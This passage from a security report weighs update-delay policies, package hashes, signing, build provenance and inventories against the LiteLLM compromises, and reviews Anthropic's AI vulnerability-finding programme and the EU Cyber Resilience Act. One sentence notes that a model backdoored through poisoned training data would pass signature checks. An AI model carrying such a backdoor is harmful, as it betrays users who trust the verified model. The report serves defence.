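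Waiting leaves known flaws open for longer. For most flaws this matters little, because attackers never use them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic's research. That rate may be unusually low, since maintainers often heard about these flaws before the public did. But for the few flaws that attackers do use, a three-day delay can decide whether an attack succeeds.

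Companies can therefore use separate rules for ordinary releases and urgent repairs.

| Policy | Malicious release caught within three hours | Malicious release caught after five days | Urgent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install everything immediately | Usually arrives if the company updates often | Arrives | Arrives immediately |
| Wait three days for everything | Blocked | Arrives | Arrives three days late |
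| Wait three days, except for verified security repairs | Blocked unless it passes as a repair | Arrives | Arrives immediately |

The third policy is the best of these, provided the company has a good way to verify repairs. Otherwise, an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A notice from the project isn't enough, because someone who controls the project's accounts may be able to publish one. The company could instead require an outside body, such as CERT/CC, to confirm both the flaw and the version that fixes it. The company's engineers could also read the changes. For example, a repair for an unsafe message handler should change how the program reads messages, so code that searches the machine for passwords would be suspicious.

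Such checks take time, and sometimes no fix exists yet. Isolation can reduce the risk in the meantime. An operator who blocks outside connections to a vulnerable server can spend a day verifying the fix without leaving the server exposed to outsiders.

Maintainers face a similar conflict between speed and care, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its approval rule shortly before the October attack.

### What signatures, provenance and inventories prove

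Several technical checks can help a company verify what it installs, but each answers a narrow question.

The simplest safeguard is to check each package against a recorded hash. Mozilla.ai recommends storing the hash of each approved package and having pip reject any file that doesn't match. This proves that the file is the same one that was approved, but not that it was safe to begin with.

A signed release carries a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The code proves that someone with the key approved that exact file, but not whether that person was the maintainer or someone who stole the key.

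Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was built, usually naming the source code and the automated pipeline used. It lets users detect a package that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password, but it can't show that the source code was harmless.

A component inventory, or software bill of materials, is most useful after an attack, when a company can search it to find every affected system, including those that received the compromised package through another dependency. Inventories of finished products usually leave out the tools used to build them, so an inventory of LiteLLM would not have shown its users that the build pipeline ran Trivy.

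Model signing applies the method used for signed software releases to model weights. Checking the signature can reveal that someone replaced a model after its publisher signed it, but a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data would still pass this check.

The table applies these checks to the two LiteLLM compromises and to the unsafe message code that SGLang's programmers copied from vLLM.

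| Check | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Copied flaw in SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded hash | Blocks the new file | Blocks the new file | No help |
| Signed release | Helps if the attackers couldn't reach the signing key | No help, since the pipeline signed the package | No help |
| Build provenance | Shows that LiteLLM's pipeline didn't build the package | Helps only if it names the false source and someone notices | No help |
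| Component inventory | Finds victims afterwards | Finds victims afterwards | Lists SGLang but not the code from vLLM |
| Model signing | No help | No help | No help |

None of these checks would have revealed the copied flaw, because SGLang's releases were genuine. Once the flaw has its own CVE number, an inventory can at least help operators find the machines that run SGLang.

The October attack also contradicts a claim by Mozilla.ai, whose gateway competes with LiteLLM. Mozilla.ai recommends trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a project's packages only from a particular automated workflow, so maintainers have no permanent password for a thief to steal. It says this "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that a compromised developer account can't then publish a malicious package. Trusted publishing does block uploads with a stolen PyPI password, the method used in March, but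 the October attacker had an account with permission to change the workflow itself.

Mozilla.ai also suggests downloading a package and comparing its contents with the project's public source code, which might have worked in both cases. In March the package contained malicious code that wasn't in the public source. In October the pipeline took its code from a lookalike repository, so a comparison with the genuine one would probably have shown a difference. This check is laborious for a company with thousands of dependencies, but one organisation could do it for a popular package and publish the result.

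### Whether maintainers can repair what AI finds

Hardening also depends on people with time to write fixes, and AI has made flaws far easier to find than to fix. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and records the results in a public ledger. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck's count of the ledger for 2 November was 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

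The figure of 217 understates the repairs, since Anthropic's dashboard for the same day counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used the ledger's status labels, while the dashboard counts any released fix, even if the maintainers never replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though his own organisation runs a smaller AI search for flaws.

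| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the reported flaws. That share may rise, because many of the reports were probably recent. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries in the eight weeks before the count. The larger backlog is at an earlier step, where people check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is still limited by how many findings people can check.

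The 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that outside companies reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It excludes the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms.

curl's maintainers received 45 such reports in November after joining OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says they confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low number. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but too quick to call a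 bug a vulnerability. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting for repairs when he wrote, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the program.

The reports often came with proposed patches. Some patches were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Free scanning therefore finds flaws but leaves maintainers with much of the work of repairing them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that reports already overwhelm many projects and says the service is for those that can keep up. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers had asked the company in May to slow down.

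Large companies seem better able to repair their own software. By late November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source repairs. Still, it suggests that a frontier lab could help its suppliers by lending them engineers as well as sending reports.

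Maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws before disclosure. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, compared with the standard 90 days. A shorter period puts pressure on slow projects and lets users learn of flaws sooner, but attackers also learn of those that understaffed projects haven't fixed.

A released fix still has to reach users. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If AI developers are similarly slow, most would gain more from updating faster than they would lose by waiting three days to check a release.

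### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes some of this work a legal duty for manufacturers, its term for the businesses responsible for hardware and software supplied commercially on the EU market. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

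A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The reports go through a single platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. The Act requires ENISA to protect this platform, which could become a valuable target because it will hold details of flaws that have no fix yet.

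The Act's definition of a severe incident includes one that puts malicious code into a product or a user's systems. The October LiteLLM release would fit that definition if the company counts as a manufacturer on the EU market. It may, since it sells a hosted service alongside its free software.

From December 2027, manufacturers must take care that outside components, including free software from unpaid volunteers, don't make their products insecure. They must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must fix it in its own product and report it to the component's maintainer. If it has written a repair, it must share the code. Requiring this could ease some of the shortage of repairs, because a company could no longer fix only its own copy and leave everyone else exposed.

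The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are non-profit foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts Ray and safetensors, probably qualifies. Stewards must have a documented policy for secure development and handling vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that they must also report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to the extent they are involved in development.

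Individuals who contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties under the Act, and a company's financial support does not by itself make a free project commercial. A frontier lab can therefore pay for repairs to a library without making its volunteers legally responsible as manufacturers.

The Act may not cover much of what frontier labs do. It generally excludes cloud services, which come under a separate EU directive, unless a product needs the service to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for designing the service. If a lab's desktop application sends requests to the lab's own model, the Act would probably cover that part of the service, but it might not cover a model that customers reach only through a website.

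Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported in June that 66% of open-source practitioners were unprepared for the Cyber Resilience Act's deadline and unaware of it, according to the Open Source Security Foundation.

The Act could eventually produce better evidence about shared components. Authorities may ask manufacturers of certain types of product for their software inventories and combine them, without naming companies, to assess how far the EU depends on particular software. If they did this for AI products, they could measure dependencies that researchers can't see in public repositories.
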